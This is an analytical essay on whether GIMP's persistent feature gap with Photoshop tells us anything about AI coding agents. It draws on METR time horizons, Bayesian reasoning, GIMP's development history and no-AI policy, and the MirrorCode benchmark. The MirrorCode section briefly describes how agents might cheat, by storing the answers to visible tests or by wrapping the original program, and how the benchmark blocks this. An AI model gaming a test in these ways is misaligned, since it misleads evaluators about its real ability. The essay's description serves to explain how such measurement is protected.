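# Open-source feature gaps, such as GIMP versus Photoshop, as a test of AI's power to expand software

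## The argument and the premises it needs

GIMP, the GNU Image Manipulation Program, is a free program for editing photographs and other pixel images. Its developers, mostly volunteers, have worked on it since the mid-1990s. Photoshop is the best-known commercial program for the same work. Adobe sells it by subscription and pays a staff to improve it. Photoshop does a number of things that GIMP does not do or does clearly worse, and this difference is the *feature gap* between them. If the gap closed, the two programs would be at *parity*, meaning that a Photoshop user could switch to GIMP without losing anything they rely on.

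GIMP is open-source software, so anyone may read its code, change it and pass on the changed version. An outsider who wants to change the official version submits a proposal, usually called a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, someone with authority over the project, reviews the proposal and then merges or rejects it. Anyone unhappy with the maintainers' decisions can copy the code and start a *fork*, a separate version that can be developed without their consent.

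A *coding agent* is an AI model that writes code over many steps with little or no human help. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the program or its tests, reads the error messages and tries again.

Some people see a test of AI here. If coding agents were superhuman at long software projects, the reasoning goes, GIMP would soon catch up with Photoshop, since GIMP's code is open to everybody and Photoshop itself shows what is missing. GIMP has not caught up, so the agents cannot be that good. Spelled out, the argument runs:

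1. Coding agents can do expert software work that would take a person months.
2. Coding labour is the *binding constraint* on GIMP: the input whose shortage sets the pace, so that more of anything else would change little.
3. Someone pays for the agents and points them at the gap.
4. The project accepts the work, or a fork built on it wins users.
5. People can specify the gap, and code can close it.
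6. Enough time has passed.
7. If 1 to 6 all hold, the gap has closed.
8. The gap is still open.
9. So premise 1 is false.

The last step does not follow, because lines 7 and 8 entail only that at least one of the six premises is false, not which one. Pierre Duhem made the same point about physics in 1906, when he argued that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only the whole group of assumptions that produced the prediction. To conclude from an open gap that agents are weak, the sceptic has to establish premises 2 to 6 on other grounds.

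### The premises one at a time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In January 2026 the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5 (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached about twelve hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the models could already do nearly all the tasks. METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can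 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so at that pace AIs would reach month-long tasks two doublings, or about seven months, after week-long ones. This extrapolation is rough. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Still, premise 1 looks slightly premature on METR's mixed suite.

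It came true earlier for one kind of work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models at between a month and several years for tasks that need no new ideas and whose results a machine can easily check. At 90% success the horizon is far shorter. The horizon is so long on these tasks because the agent can build a set of tests and work against it until the budget runs out, so it can find and fix bad decisions when tests fail.

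Greenblatt also tried this on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, after one or two hours spent writing guidance and with occasional nudges to keep going. One result matched or nearly matched a large closed-source program in some respects but fell short in others, with bugs and missing features. The other seemed likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Greenblatt did not name the programs, so nobody else can judge how close the better one came to parity. Still, an agent got part of the way to matching a closed-source program, and a test that counts gaps only as "open" or "closed" would not record that progress.

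Some of the work needed to close GIMP's gap is surely of this *easy-to-verify* kind. An automatic test can compare a filter's output with the correct pixels, or check that a file opens with its layers intact. But Redwood Research found agents strongest on well-specified programs that run entirely from typed commands, with no need for vision or for operating a graphical interface. People use an image editor by looking and drawing, and it is hard to write a test for whether a brush feels right.

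Premise 5 holds for some items on GIMP's roadmap, but for others only after a designer has done some work. The developers hope to include an inpainting tool, which fills in part of a picture, in version 3.6. Its status is "No", although a third-party plug-in has long offered the same thing, because the developers want a version in the program's core. Whether that counts as a gap depends on whether the user has the plug-in. Another entry proposes to rework foreground selection as a tool for picking out particles or the borders of objects. Somebody has to decide how such a tool should behave before an agent has anything to test its work against.

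The argument depends most on premise 2, which people disputed well before agents could work for days. An early 2025 LessWrong forum post, *How much are LLMs actually boosting real world programmer productivity?*, made a more general version of the argument: coding assistants had been out for about two years and many developers reported working five or ten times faster, but the field's output showed no corresponding rise. The "shovelware" argument, which looks for a flood of new apps, has the same form. One reply to the post described a firm where each task takes an analyst, a programmer and a tester one day each. If the programmer becomes five times faster, the firm still finishes only one task a day, because the analyst and the tester can each still handle only one.

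The same point holds for a single person's hours. The programmer Simon Willison estimated that language models made him two to five times as productive at typing code into a computer, but added that this is a small part of an engineer's job. Suppose, for illustration, that coding takes 30% of the hours that a feature needs. Making that part five times faster multiplies total output by 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/5), or about 1.3. Even instantaneous coding would multiply it by only 1/0.7, or about 1.4. Much faster coding makes a project much faster only if coding takes up nearly all the hours. That is probably more likely in a volunteer project short of programmers than in a company that employs analysts and testers, so premise 2 has some plausibility. But it is a factual claim about GIMP, and people who make the argument usually assume it is true.

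Someone also has to pay for the agents. Greenblatt's estimate assumes that they may spend about as much on computing and experiments as a human would cost for the same job, so months of expert work could cost roughly months of an expert's salary. GIMP has no sales revenue, and its contributors mostly give time rather than money. Prices are falling, and a sponsor might appear. But premise 3 requires someone with a budget who prefers this project to every other use of the same agents, and a capable model doesn't guarantee that such a person exists.

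Even when AI has written the code, a maintainer still has to read it. Sam Saffron, a co-founder of the forum software Discourse, wrote in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* (2025) that AI tools have made code easy to write "but they haven't made code review cheap". METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives one reason review took so long at that time. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, agents of early 2025 often wrote code that worked but could not be merged as it stood, because of missing tests, bad formatting or poor general quality. Those agents are now old, but maintainers still have a queue of code to review. Geerling, in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, reports that GitHub, the main host of open-source code, has responded by letting projects switch off pull requests altogether. Some projects refuse AI-written code whatever its quality;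 Talk Python To Me's *AI contributions and maintainer load in open source* (2026) found widely different policies across 86 foundations and projects. A fork avoids the need for the maintainers' approval, but it then has to find its own users.

As for time, the five-hour horizon that Cotra reports was the best on METR's suite in January 2026. Even on easy-to-verify work, agents able to do months of labour had been public for less than a year by December. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought that a fivefold speed-up lasting a year would look from outside like the change in software between 2017 and 2022, which had not struck them as large. The sceptic can fairly object that a superhuman agent compresses months of coding into days, but review, release schedules and users' willingness to learn a new program still depend on how fast people move.

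### Two readings of "superhuman"

In May 2026, a pseudonymous writer, gizmo64k, asked a question close to the GIMP one in *The vibecoding hype vs. reality* (also titled "Where are the vibecoded Photoshops?"). *Vibe coding* means making software by describing it to a model and accepting the code after reading little or none of it. If it worked as people say, gizmo64k wrote, "the world should be drowning in vibecoded artifacts right now". Gizmo64k asked where the vibe-coded Photoshop, Excel and Blender were, and concluded that "the category is empty".

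gizmo64k's essay criticizes people who use "vibecoded" as an insult, not AI coding itself. It divides software work into three levels: typing the code, verifying it, and deciding what to build and how. A model can take over the typing, but if that were all the work, complex vibe-coded programs would be everywhere. The essay treats that category as empty, and concludes that when a serious program does come out of work with an AI, someone has done the verifying and deciding, so the insult is unwarranted. This inference is open to the same objections as the GIMP one, since a lack of money, users or time could also explain why such programs are missing. The claim that the category is empty also predates the AI-built Photoshop clones of October 2026. The three levels are still useful, because "superhuman at software" could mean superhuman at the first level or at all three.

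Forecasters have mostly kept the ability to write code separate from the ability to decide what to build. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define a "superhuman coder" as a system that does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and that the company can run on 5% of its computing budget in 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers. The definition covers implementing an experiment, but not coming up with it or deciding what to work on first. They also treat working from only a vague description of the goal, without supplied tests, as a separate hurdle on the way there. Lifland's median guess for the time needed to clear it at the 2024 rate of progress was six months, and Jurkovic's was three. The professional forecasters they consulted said about eighteen months. GIMP's roadmap is much closer to a vague description than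 to a set of tests.

The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) similarly distinguishes an Automated Coder, which a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers, from a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. GIMP's gap with Photoshop could stay open for years even with an Automated Coder. In that case, the shortage would be in design, review or money rather than coding.

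The sceptic has a much better argument on the wider reading. Even if unclear specifications, missing tests and overworked maintainers are what hold GIMP back, people deal with all of these, mostly at a keyboard. An outstanding developer who joined the project would respond to a vague roadmap entry by watching retouchers at work and drawing mock-ups. They would write the missing tests and cut each change down until a tired maintainer could check it in ten minutes. If the maintainers still refused, the developer would start a fork and make it good enough that users moved, as LibreOffice's developers did with OpenOffice after 2010. An agent that is superhuman at the whole job should do all of this better and sooner. So a defender of the agents who replies that the real constraint is design, testing or trust is naming another thing that the agents can't yet do.

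This reply is correct but incomplete. It rules out premises 2 and 5, and most of premise 4, as independent excuses. The remaining obstacles are weaker. Someone must still assign the agent the task and pay for it. Maintainers who reject AI code on principle won't accept it just because it is better, and people are slow to switch from a program they use to earn a living. An agent that was cheap to run and persuasive would reduce even these obstacles.

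GIMP's missing features add little to the sceptic's case against the wider claim about the agents of 2026, because more direct evidence already exists. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The AI Futures forecasters did not think that even the narrower milestone, an Automated Coder, had arrived. One of them estimated in the summer that AI was making software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, and expected an Automated Coder to correspond to a speed-up of about twenty times. An open feature gap is therefore consistent with what more direct measurements already show about judgement, but it provides little evidence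 about coding.

### How far an open gap should move a belief

"Says little" can be made more exact with Bayes' rule. All the figures here are illustrative. Start with a 50% probability that agents are superhuman at coding. If they are not, the gap almost certainly stays open: say 95%, which leaves 5% for GIMP catching up by ordinary means. If they are, the gap may still stay open because one of the other premises fails: say 60%. The probability that agents are superhuman, given an open gap, is then

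0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30 / 0.775 ≈ 39%.

Someone who thinks superhuman agents would almost always close the gap disagrees only about one number, using 0.05 instead of 0.6, which lowers the answer to 5%.

| If agents are superhuman, the gap stays open with probability | Belief after seeing an open gap | Belief after seeing a closed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 39% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 95% |

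The two outcomes are equally informative in the second row but not in the first, where an open gap multiplies the odds of superhuman agents by 0.6/0.95, about 0.63, and a closed gap multiplies them by 0.4/0.05, which is 8. This is because a gap can stay open for many reasons unrelated to the agents' ability, whereas few things apart from very capable agents would close it quickly.

Belonging in the second row requires near certainty about the premises. Suppose that premise 1 is true and that the other five are independent and equally probable. For the gap to close with probability 0.95, each of the five must be about 99% certain. If each is 83% certain, which is still fairly confident, the chance that all five hold is only about 0.4, as in the first row. On the wider reading of "superhuman", fewer premises are separate from the agents' ability. If only the premises about payment and time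 remain separate, at 83% each, the gap stays open with probability of about 0.31, and an open gap lowers the same 50% prior to about 25%. The sceptic's reply therefore makes roughly the difference between 39% and 25%.

An enthusiast still can't ignore the open gap. A commenter on LessWrong's *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* appealed to the rule that applies here, conservation of expected evidence, under which anyone who would raise their estimate on seeing one result must lower it, at least a little, on seeing the opposite. In the first row, an open gap has a probability of 0.775 and lowers the hypothesis's probability by about 11 percentage points, while a closed gap has a probability of 0.225 and would raise it by about 39. Multiplying each change by its probability gives an equal expected loss and gain, a little under 9 points each.

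## GIMP and Photoshop: why the gap exists and how it has moved

For most of GIMP's history, premise 2 was roughly true because the project was short of programmers. GIMP's anniversary post *This is 25* (2020) says the team had tried to do "too many things at once with too few active developers". But more code would close only part of the gap with Photoshop, and since at least March 2025 the project has refused code written by AI.

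### What the gap consists of

Print designers have complained for about twenty years that GIMP cannot edit in CMYK, the cyan, magenta, yellow and black of printing inks. Most image files store three numbers for each pixel, for the red, green and blue light that a screen mixes. Photoshop has had a CMYK mode, which stores the four ink amounts instead, since 1991. According to GIMP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, GIMP can open and save CMYK files but converts them to red, green and blue for editing. That loses information, because different mixtures of four inks can produce the same three numbers. Small text set in pure black may be saved as a mixture of all four inks, which looks blurred if the printing plates are slightly out of line. The developers give no date for a full CMYK mode, and think its more advanced features would need a new developer who worked on nothing else.

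Other missing functions let users change an edit after making it. An *adjustment layer* in Photoshop holds a correction, such as a change in contrast, that applies to every layer beneath it. The user can alter or remove the correction at any time. A *smart object* keeps the original of an inserted picture, so the user can shrink the picture and later enlarge it without losing detail. Photoshop got adjustment layers in 1996 and smart objects in 2005. GIMP got something close to each in March 2026.

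GIMP also has speed problems. Painting and zooming used to slow down on a rotated canvas because GIMP also rotated the checkerboard that marks transparent areas. A new contributor, woot000, found the cause and stopped the checkerboard from rotating, according to GIMP's *Development Update, August 2026* (2026). Saving is slow because GIMP rewrites the whole project file each time, in XCF, a format that dates from 1997. Jehan Pagès, the maintainer, is designing a new format that would let GIMP rewrite only the parts that have changed.

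Professionals also exchange work as PSD files, Photoshop's own format, and a program that opens these badly is of little use to them. GIMP's developers based most of their PSD support on Adobe's public specification, which Adobe last updated in 2019. Newer PSD files store many features in a text format, called descriptors, that Adobe has barely documented. Jacob Boerema has written code to read descriptors, so the coming version 3.4 can open a PSD file with its text still editable and convert a number of Photoshop's adjustment layers to the nearest GIMP filters. Those filters may not be close enough for a retoucher whose client will reopen the file in Photoshop. An AI agent improving PSD support could test its work automatically, but only against images that someone had first produced with a paid copy of Photoshop.

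The interface gap is harder to list as features. To draw a circle in Photoshop, a user picks the ellipse tool and drags. In GIMP, according to its FAQ, the user makes an elliptical selection while holding Shift, then chooses a menu command that paints along its edge. The developers add that GIMP may not be the best program for someone who mostly works with shapes. They have since started on a shape tool, which was the subject of the newest post in GIMP's *Recent News* in early December 2026. They also say that most of GIMP's source code relates to the interface in some way, so a redesign would involve changing much of the program.

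Photoshop users rely on some things that programming alone cannot supply. Pantone owns the colour libraries that let designers specify an exact ink. Adobe stopped including most of them in 2022, and users who want them now pay Pantone separately. Photoshop's generative fill, which paints new content into a selected area from a typed description, depends on models that Adobe trained on pictures it had the rights to use, and on servers that cost money with each use. GIMP could connect to another company's model or run a smaller one on the user's computer, but somebody would still have to train that model and, if it ran on a server, pay for its use.

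Habit also contributes to the gap. PhotoGimp is a free set of configuration files that gives GIMP a layout and keyboard shortcuts like Photoshop's. It adds very little to what GIMP can do, yet Paris (2026), in *I turned Gimp into Photoshop*, considered cancelling an Adobe subscription after installing it. In September, AppleInsider's *How to escape Photoshop's clutches by installing PhotoGimp* (2026) guided Mac users through the same switch. One reviewer is thin evidence, but for that reviewer, unfamiliarity accounted for a good part of the gap, and PhotoGimp's settings nearly closed it.

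### Non-destructive editing and the move to GEGL

A program that applies a blur destructively overwrites the original pixels with the blurred ones. The user can undo the blur for a while but cannot weaken it a week later. A *non-destructive* program keeps the original pixels and a list of operations, and computes the visible picture from both. To weaken the blur, the user changes one number in the list, and the program recomputes the picture.

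GIMP's old core could not work this way. It stored each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and its tools and filters read and wrote those numbers directly. If a user halved a picture's brightness and then doubled it, a pixel with the value 101 became 50, because the core could not store the fraction, and then 100. Over the full range, this reduced 256 levels of brightness to 128, and a longer list of operations could do more damage. A new core therefore had to store pixels much more precisely. It also had to keep each operation in a form the program could adjust and move, and recompute only the area a change affected, so that users would not have to wait after every small adjustment.

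The new core was GEGL, the Generic Graphics Library, which programmers connected with the film-effects studio Rhythm & Hues began in 2000. GEGL represents an image as a graph of operations that pixels pass through to produce the visible picture. GIMP first used it in 2008, for some colour operations. In the spring of 2012 Michael Natterer, then GIMP's maintainer, and Øyvind Kolås, GEGL's lead developer, moved most of GIMP's core onto it in about three weeks. But the first stable release with that work, version 2.10, didn't come out until April 2018.

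Two people wrote most of the new core in three weeks, but the project then took six years to turn it into a version that ordinary users could install. It still had to convert dozens of filters, recover lost speed and repair what the change had broken, and this work was also largely programming. The delay therefore supports premise 2, although a short burst of fast coding did not end it. A port like this is probably close to what the agents of late 2026 do best, because most of the converted filters can be checked against the old program's output, apart from rounding differences.

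In version 2.10, users still could not edit a filter after applying it, because GIMP stored the result that GEGL computed as plain pixels. Before making filters editable, the team replaced GTK 2, the library that draws GIMP's windows and buttons, with its successor, GTK 3. In an interview with GIMP (2017), Natterer expected this second port to "go as fast as possible", with few new features in the meantime. It shipped in version 3.0 in March 2025, almost seven years after 2.10. The team had also been rebuilding how GIMP handles colour, which meant changing thousands of lines of code. GIMP (2024) warned that this work would make a test version unstable.

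Version 3.0 finally kept filters editable and let plug-in developers create such filters. According to GIMP (2025), Natterer spent several days of a conference soon after the release cleaning up the filter code to reduce bugs and make later work easier.

The most Photoshop-like additions came in GIMP 3.2. The release notes describe *link layers*, which display an outside image file and update when that file changes. The developers compare them to Photoshop's linked smart objects. In *GIMP 3.2 released*, a discussion that F3nd0 (2026) started, one user recalled shrinking a picture, enlarging it two seconds later, finding it degraded, and having to delete the layer and import the picture again. A link layer avoids this because GIMP can go back to the original file. Users can also now get the effect of an adjustment layer. They create an empty layer group, set it to "Pass through" and put a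 filter on it, and the filter then changes every layer below. Someone coming from Photoshop has to learn these three steps in place of one command.

Version 3.2 also introduced *vector layers*, which store a shape as a path and so stay sharp at any size. According to GIMP (2025), a student named Hendrik Boom began the code in 2006, in Google's summer programme for open-source projects. At least four other developers updated it over the years before a contributor known as CmykStudent finished it, with early design advice from three artists and designers. Usable code existed for much of that time, but none of the earlier developers stayed long enough to finish it.

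| Version | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | April 2018 | Image processing through GEGL, with higher precision |
| 3.0 | March 2025 | Editable filters; GTK 3 |
| 3.2 | March 2026 | Link layers, vector layers, a substitute for adjustment layers |
| 3.2.8 | November 2026 | Bug fixes and small improvements |
| 3.4 | In development | Better PSD import, filters on layer masks, editable gradients |

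### Who does the work, and the money

GIMP's *2021 annual report* (2021) counted 91 contributors to the main code repository that year, 41 of them developers. Most of the others translated the interface or supplied icons and documentation. The *2022 annual report* (2023) counted 87 contributors, including 35 developers, of whom only seven were core developers with ten or more commits (saved sets of changes). Commits to the two main branches still rose, from 1,586 to 1,737. A few people evidently do most of the work. GIMP's *Wilber Week 2025* records that twelve team members, not all of them programmers, came to a working meeting in Spain in July 2025.

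In a post on funding, GIMP (2021) wrote that skilled developers had come and gone for years as jobs and families took up their time. The project responded then by promoting two personal crowdfunding campaigns.

Since then money has become less scarce. Alexandre Prokoudine, a contributor until 2022, roughly estimated in Libre Arts' *GIMP at LGM2026* (2026) that the project had about $2 million after selling its bitcoin. The GNOME Foundation, a nonprofit that supports free desktop software, holds the money, and a committee of nine GIMP contributors decides how to spend it. By April 2026 the committee had made two test grants, to Pagès and Kolås, and a second round was waiting for administrative approval. In the forum thread *GIMP at LGM2026* (2026), GIMP contributors explained that the foundation's leadership had changed several times and that they had to restart the process each time. They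 also mentioned American auditing rules, and one thought approval was now very close.

At an illustrative $100,000 a year, $2 million would pay one developer for twenty years, or it could buy a great deal of agent time. GIMP is therefore closer to meeting premise 3 than its lack of revenue suggests, although in spring 2026 it could not spend its money quickly on anything.

### Faster releases, without AI

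GIMP took almost seven years to get from 2.10 to 3.0 and one year to get from 3.0 to 3.2. The project attributes the faster release to its effort to streamline the release process after 3.0 and to having finished the two big ports by then. Coding agents also became strong over this period, so someone who saw only the dates might credit them instead. The newest release, 3.2.8, has no major new features, and Sneddon (2026), in *GIMP 3.2.8 released with improved text tool, performance*, describes it as the fourth maintenance update of the series.

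The release notes and progress reports of this period credit work to named people, often volunteers with one small fix each, and never to an AI. At a conference in April 2026, Pagès said that the team had adopted a strict no-AI policy. According to Libre Arts, the rule appears on a web page about internships and in a template that the team updated in March 2025 on GitLab, where the project manages its code. GIMP's *Submit your first patch* does not mention the rule, so a newcomer could miss it. Some contributor may have used an agent without saying so, but there is no sign that AI wrote any substantial part of 3.0 or 3.2.

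Projects related to GIMP have similar rules. In March 2025 a developer of Loupe, the GNOME desktop's image viewer, announced a ban on AI-generated contributions in *Loupe no longer allows generative AI contributions*, citing the effect on quality and likely copyright violations. The maintainer of Krita, a free painting program, refuses any code from a language model. In *Policy on LLM code?*, the maintainer rejected the argument that such code is acceptable if the contributor understands it, replying that no programmer fully understands the code they work with and that people who generate code "haven't even put any thought into it".

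GIMP's developers differ on how far their objection to AI goes. David Tschumperlé, an image-processing researcher who develops the G'MIC filter collection, tried in 2023 and 2024 to set up a joint foundation with Pagès. The plan failed, partly over who the foundation was for and partly over AI. Tschumperlé had sent the group an AI-generated sketch of a mascot, and Pagès made clear that this was a serious matter. Another GIMP developer replied in the same thread that the team generally opposes models trained on people's work without permission but accepts other kinds of machine learning. This developer had proposed the inpainting tool on the roadmap for version 3.6, and colleagues had responded well. The project may therefore add AI features it considers ethical while still refusing AI-written code.

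The ban dates from version 3.0 or earlier, before any public agent could do months of expert work. Premise 4 has therefore been false for the official program throughout the period when the test could have been informative. An agent ten times as good as today's would have left the same gap in GIMP 3.2.8, unless someone had slipped its work past the reviewers or persuaded the team to change the rule. The gap in the official program is thus very little evidence about what agents can do.

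The one documented effect of AI on GIMP's pace has been to slow it. In the 3.2 release notes, the developers complain about "the infamous AI bots", automated programs that had burdened their servers. The team had to add layers of protection, which then interfered with its own release scripts.

A fork could ignore the ban, but an earlier fork, Glimpse, lasted only from 2019 to 2021. It dropped the GIMP name, which many English speakers find offensive, and aimed to modernize the interface. Tedium (2024) considered it a legitimate attempt that never got the support it deserved, partly because the argument over the name had put people off. Glimpse failed because it lacked both contributors and users. Agents could now do much of the work that those contributors would have done, but a new fork would still have to attract users.

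Checking an agent's work on GIMP has also become a little easier. In November 2026 the project announced its first automated tests that operate the interface as a person would. OpenNET's *Релиз графического редактора GIMP 3.2.8* (2026) lists a new set of tests for catching interface faults among the changes in 3.2.8. Such tests can show that a button still works after a change, but not that it is in the right place.

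### Salvatrice's argument, and the example of Blender

In September 2026 the writer Aria Salvatrice argued that GIMP's problem is its culture. Holwerda (2026) quotes the conclusion with approval in *Let's stop debating the GnuImp Manipulation Program*. Salvatrice wrote that artists will never love GIMP unless the project changes radically and makes them "the ones who call the shots". Otherwise GIMP will remain "a tinkerer's toolbox", and the project will keep putting the politics of software ahead of winning over photographers and designers. Nobody has filled the gap GIMP leaves on Linux, because everyone presented it as the program that would beat Photoshop.

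If Salvatrice is right, free labour would not help much, because the same people would direct it towards the same things. GIMP's developers do not seem to have answered the essay directly, but their FAQ addresses the same complaint. They say they are not trying to build a "Photoshop killer" and have too many ideas of their own to think much about competition. From 2006 to 2013 they worked with a professional usability architect, Peter Sikking, who interviewed professional users and wrote specifications for new tools. Since 2012 they have worked with Aryeom Han, an artist and animation director who has since become a maintainer. They think designing this way is better than copying another program's interface.

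For missing functions, the old shortage of labour explains the delay better than culture does. Once the GEGL and GTK ports were finished, the team delivered linked images and a form of adjustment layer within a year, then turned to editable text from PSD files, all of which working designers want. The interface seems to fit Salvatrice's case better. PhotoGimp gives GIMP a layout familiar to Photoshop users with little more than a folder of settings, yet outsiders had to make it. Designers have long complained that the developers ignored them, and Lance Evans repeated the complaint in Creative Bloq's *How GIMP (unintentionally) changed the world* (2024). The developers reply that they hear about as many complaints that the interface changes too much as that it changes too little, and that many people earn their living with GIMP as it is. That is a reason not to impose a new layout on everyone,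 but a weaker reason not to offer one as an option. The team generally dislikes such options because each one makes the program more complicated.

GIMP's *Project Vision* also gives Salvatrice some support. It promises both high-end photo editing and a platform for programming new image-processing algorithms. Krita's developers focused more narrowly on people who paint and draw, and Tedium believes this is why Krita avoided GIMP's troubles.

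Blender, a free program for 3D graphics and animation, is the best example of an open-source program that professionals came to choose for its quality. It started in the 1990s as the in-house tool of a Dutch animation studio, so artists used it daily from the beginning. When the company that later sold it failed, Blender's creator, Ton Roosendaal, raised €100,000 from the public in seven weeks of 2002 to buy the code and make it open source. From 2005 the Blender Foundation brought artists and developers together to make short films with the program, and the developers built or fixed whatever each film needed. Han and Pagès are doing something similar on a far smaller scale with ZeMarmot, an animated film they are making with GIMP.

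Even so, many professionals found Blender's interface forbidding until version 2.80 thoroughly redesigned it in July 2019, almost seventeen years after the code became free. That same month Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, announced a grant of $1.2 million, and other large companies soon followed. Much of the corporate money therefore arrived after the program was already good, and Blender's developers had to do most of the redesign with smaller sums. Blender had paid staff, and it also had artists in charge, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Competing was also easier in one respect, because 3D artists already divided their work among several commercial programs, whereas almost everyone in photo editing used Photoshop. Money has not removed every constraint, either. *AI Contributions Policy Proposal* calls code review and maintenance a bottleneck that Blender's developers have always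 had.

### Photoshop's new features and a free Affinity

While GIMP was catching up with the Photoshop of 1996 and 2005, Adobe kept adding features. John (2026), in *Adobe just added a brand new AI-assisted editor to Photoshop*, reported in August that the program was moving further towards editing by typed instruction. Someone who now removes a passer-by from a photograph by typing a request would miss that in GIMP more than they would have missed adjustment layers. The gap can therefore widen even in a year when GIMP's developers finish everything on their list. It could also widen while an agent worked through a list of features missing in 2025.

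GIMP also has less to gain from catching up with Photoshop than it once did. Affinity Photo, a commercial rival to Photoshop, was begun in 2009 and released in 2015, by Creative Bloq's account, which is a rough guide to how long a paid team needed before coding agents. Canva, an online design company, bought Affinity in 2024 and made it free in October 2025, except for AI tools that need a paid Canva plan. A photographer on Windows or a Mac who is tired of paying Adobe can now switch to a polished free program or try one of the AI-built Photoshop clones of October 2026, and so has less reason to give GIMP money, code or agent time. Linux users benefit less from this. Neither Adobe nor Affinity supported Linux when Evans wrote in 2024, and two years later Salvatrice still saw an unmet need there.

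## Rewriting command-line programs: the MirrorCode tests

The gap between GIMP and Photoshop can stay open however well agents write code, because GIMP's developers refuse AI-written code and Adobe keeps adding to Photoshop. A test of coding ability alone needs a fixed target, a large budget and an automatic check of the result. *MirrorCode* has all three. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, developed the benchmark with METR and released it in June 2026. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Premises 2 to 6 of the GIMP argument hold by design, since the old program is the specification, Epoch AI pays for the computing, and no maintainer or user has to accept the result. Failures are therefore due almost entirely to the limits of the agent.

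### How a task works

The 25 target programs all run from typed commands and print text. Some are small system utilities. Others compress files, analyse biological data or run code in another programming language.

The agent can run the original program as often as it needs, with any input, but cannot read its code. It also gets the program's documentation and some sample tests. It has no internet access, so it cannot look up the original code or download a library that does part of the job. Because it never sees the code, it has to design the whole program's structure itself instead of translating the old one piece by piece.

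One of the targets is gotree, a program that biologists use to edit evolutionary trees. An agent might give it a tree of six species, tell it to remove one, and read the output. It might then name a species that isn't in the tree, to learn the exact wording of the error message. Epoch AI explains that the agent's new program must print exactly the same text as the original, including error messages. Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and a task counts as solved only if the new program passes all of them.

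On average, the agent never sees 34% of the tests. If it saw them all, it could simply store the right answers. An agent might also cheat by writing a thin wrapper that passes every command to the original program, so Epoch AI scores the code in a separate environment where the original is absent. When Epoch AI explicitly told an agent to cheat, the agent found no way to do so.

MirrorCode's budgets are also unusually large. Many coding benchmarks spend $1 to $10 on a task, even one that would take a person weeks. A single MirrorCode run on one of the largest programs cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help.

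### What the agents rebuilt

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at release, 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI thinks the leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, solving only simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

The best-known result is the rebuild of gotree, a program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. At an illustrative $2,000 a week, the engineer would cost between $4,000 and $34,000.

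By the benchmark's rule, though, this run failed. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and mishandled an unusual case in a command for editing dates, an error most biologists would never notice. The strict rule counts several near misses like this one as failures. By the paper's count, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run that passed over 99% of tests. The other four never reached 99%.

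Even the failed runs usually passed 90% or more of the tests, but whether that is good enough depends on the program. If an agent rewrote GIMP's PSD import and passed 90% of tests, each based on one real file, about one in ten of a designer's files would import incorrectly, and the designer wouldn't know in advance which ones. Matching Photoshop would therefore require something closer to MirrorCode's strict rule than to a 90% pass rate.

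The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest programs, but the paper, as Clark quotes it, lists pkl among the programs that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt. Pkl is a configuration language from Apple with about 61,000 lines of code. The paper probably counts a near-perfect version as a success, as it does with gotree. The agents struggled most with ruff, which checks and reformats Python code. They also had trouble with a mathematics package and a library that checks whether emails are authentic.

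These programs are all small compared with Photoshop. The Computer History Museum published the source code of Photoshop 1.0.1, from 1990, and counted about 128,000 lines, roughly twice as many as pkl has. Today's version is far larger. Line counts are only a rough guide, since Clark gives 87,000 lines for a target that only selects and reorders the columns of a table, and most of that code presumably belongs to the toolkit around it.

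A reader of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) was unimpressed for a different reason, arguing that the targets are mostly collections of separate standard functions with plenty of published examples, so a model can write them in small pieces with little sense of how a large program fits together. This seems fair for gotree, whose 40 commands are fairly independent. It fits ruff less well, because ruff is also largely a collection of separate checks, yet it was the hardest target. Parts of GIMP are built the same way. Each filter takes in pixels and outputs pixels independently of the others. But undo, layers and selections are connected, so a change to one can break the rest.

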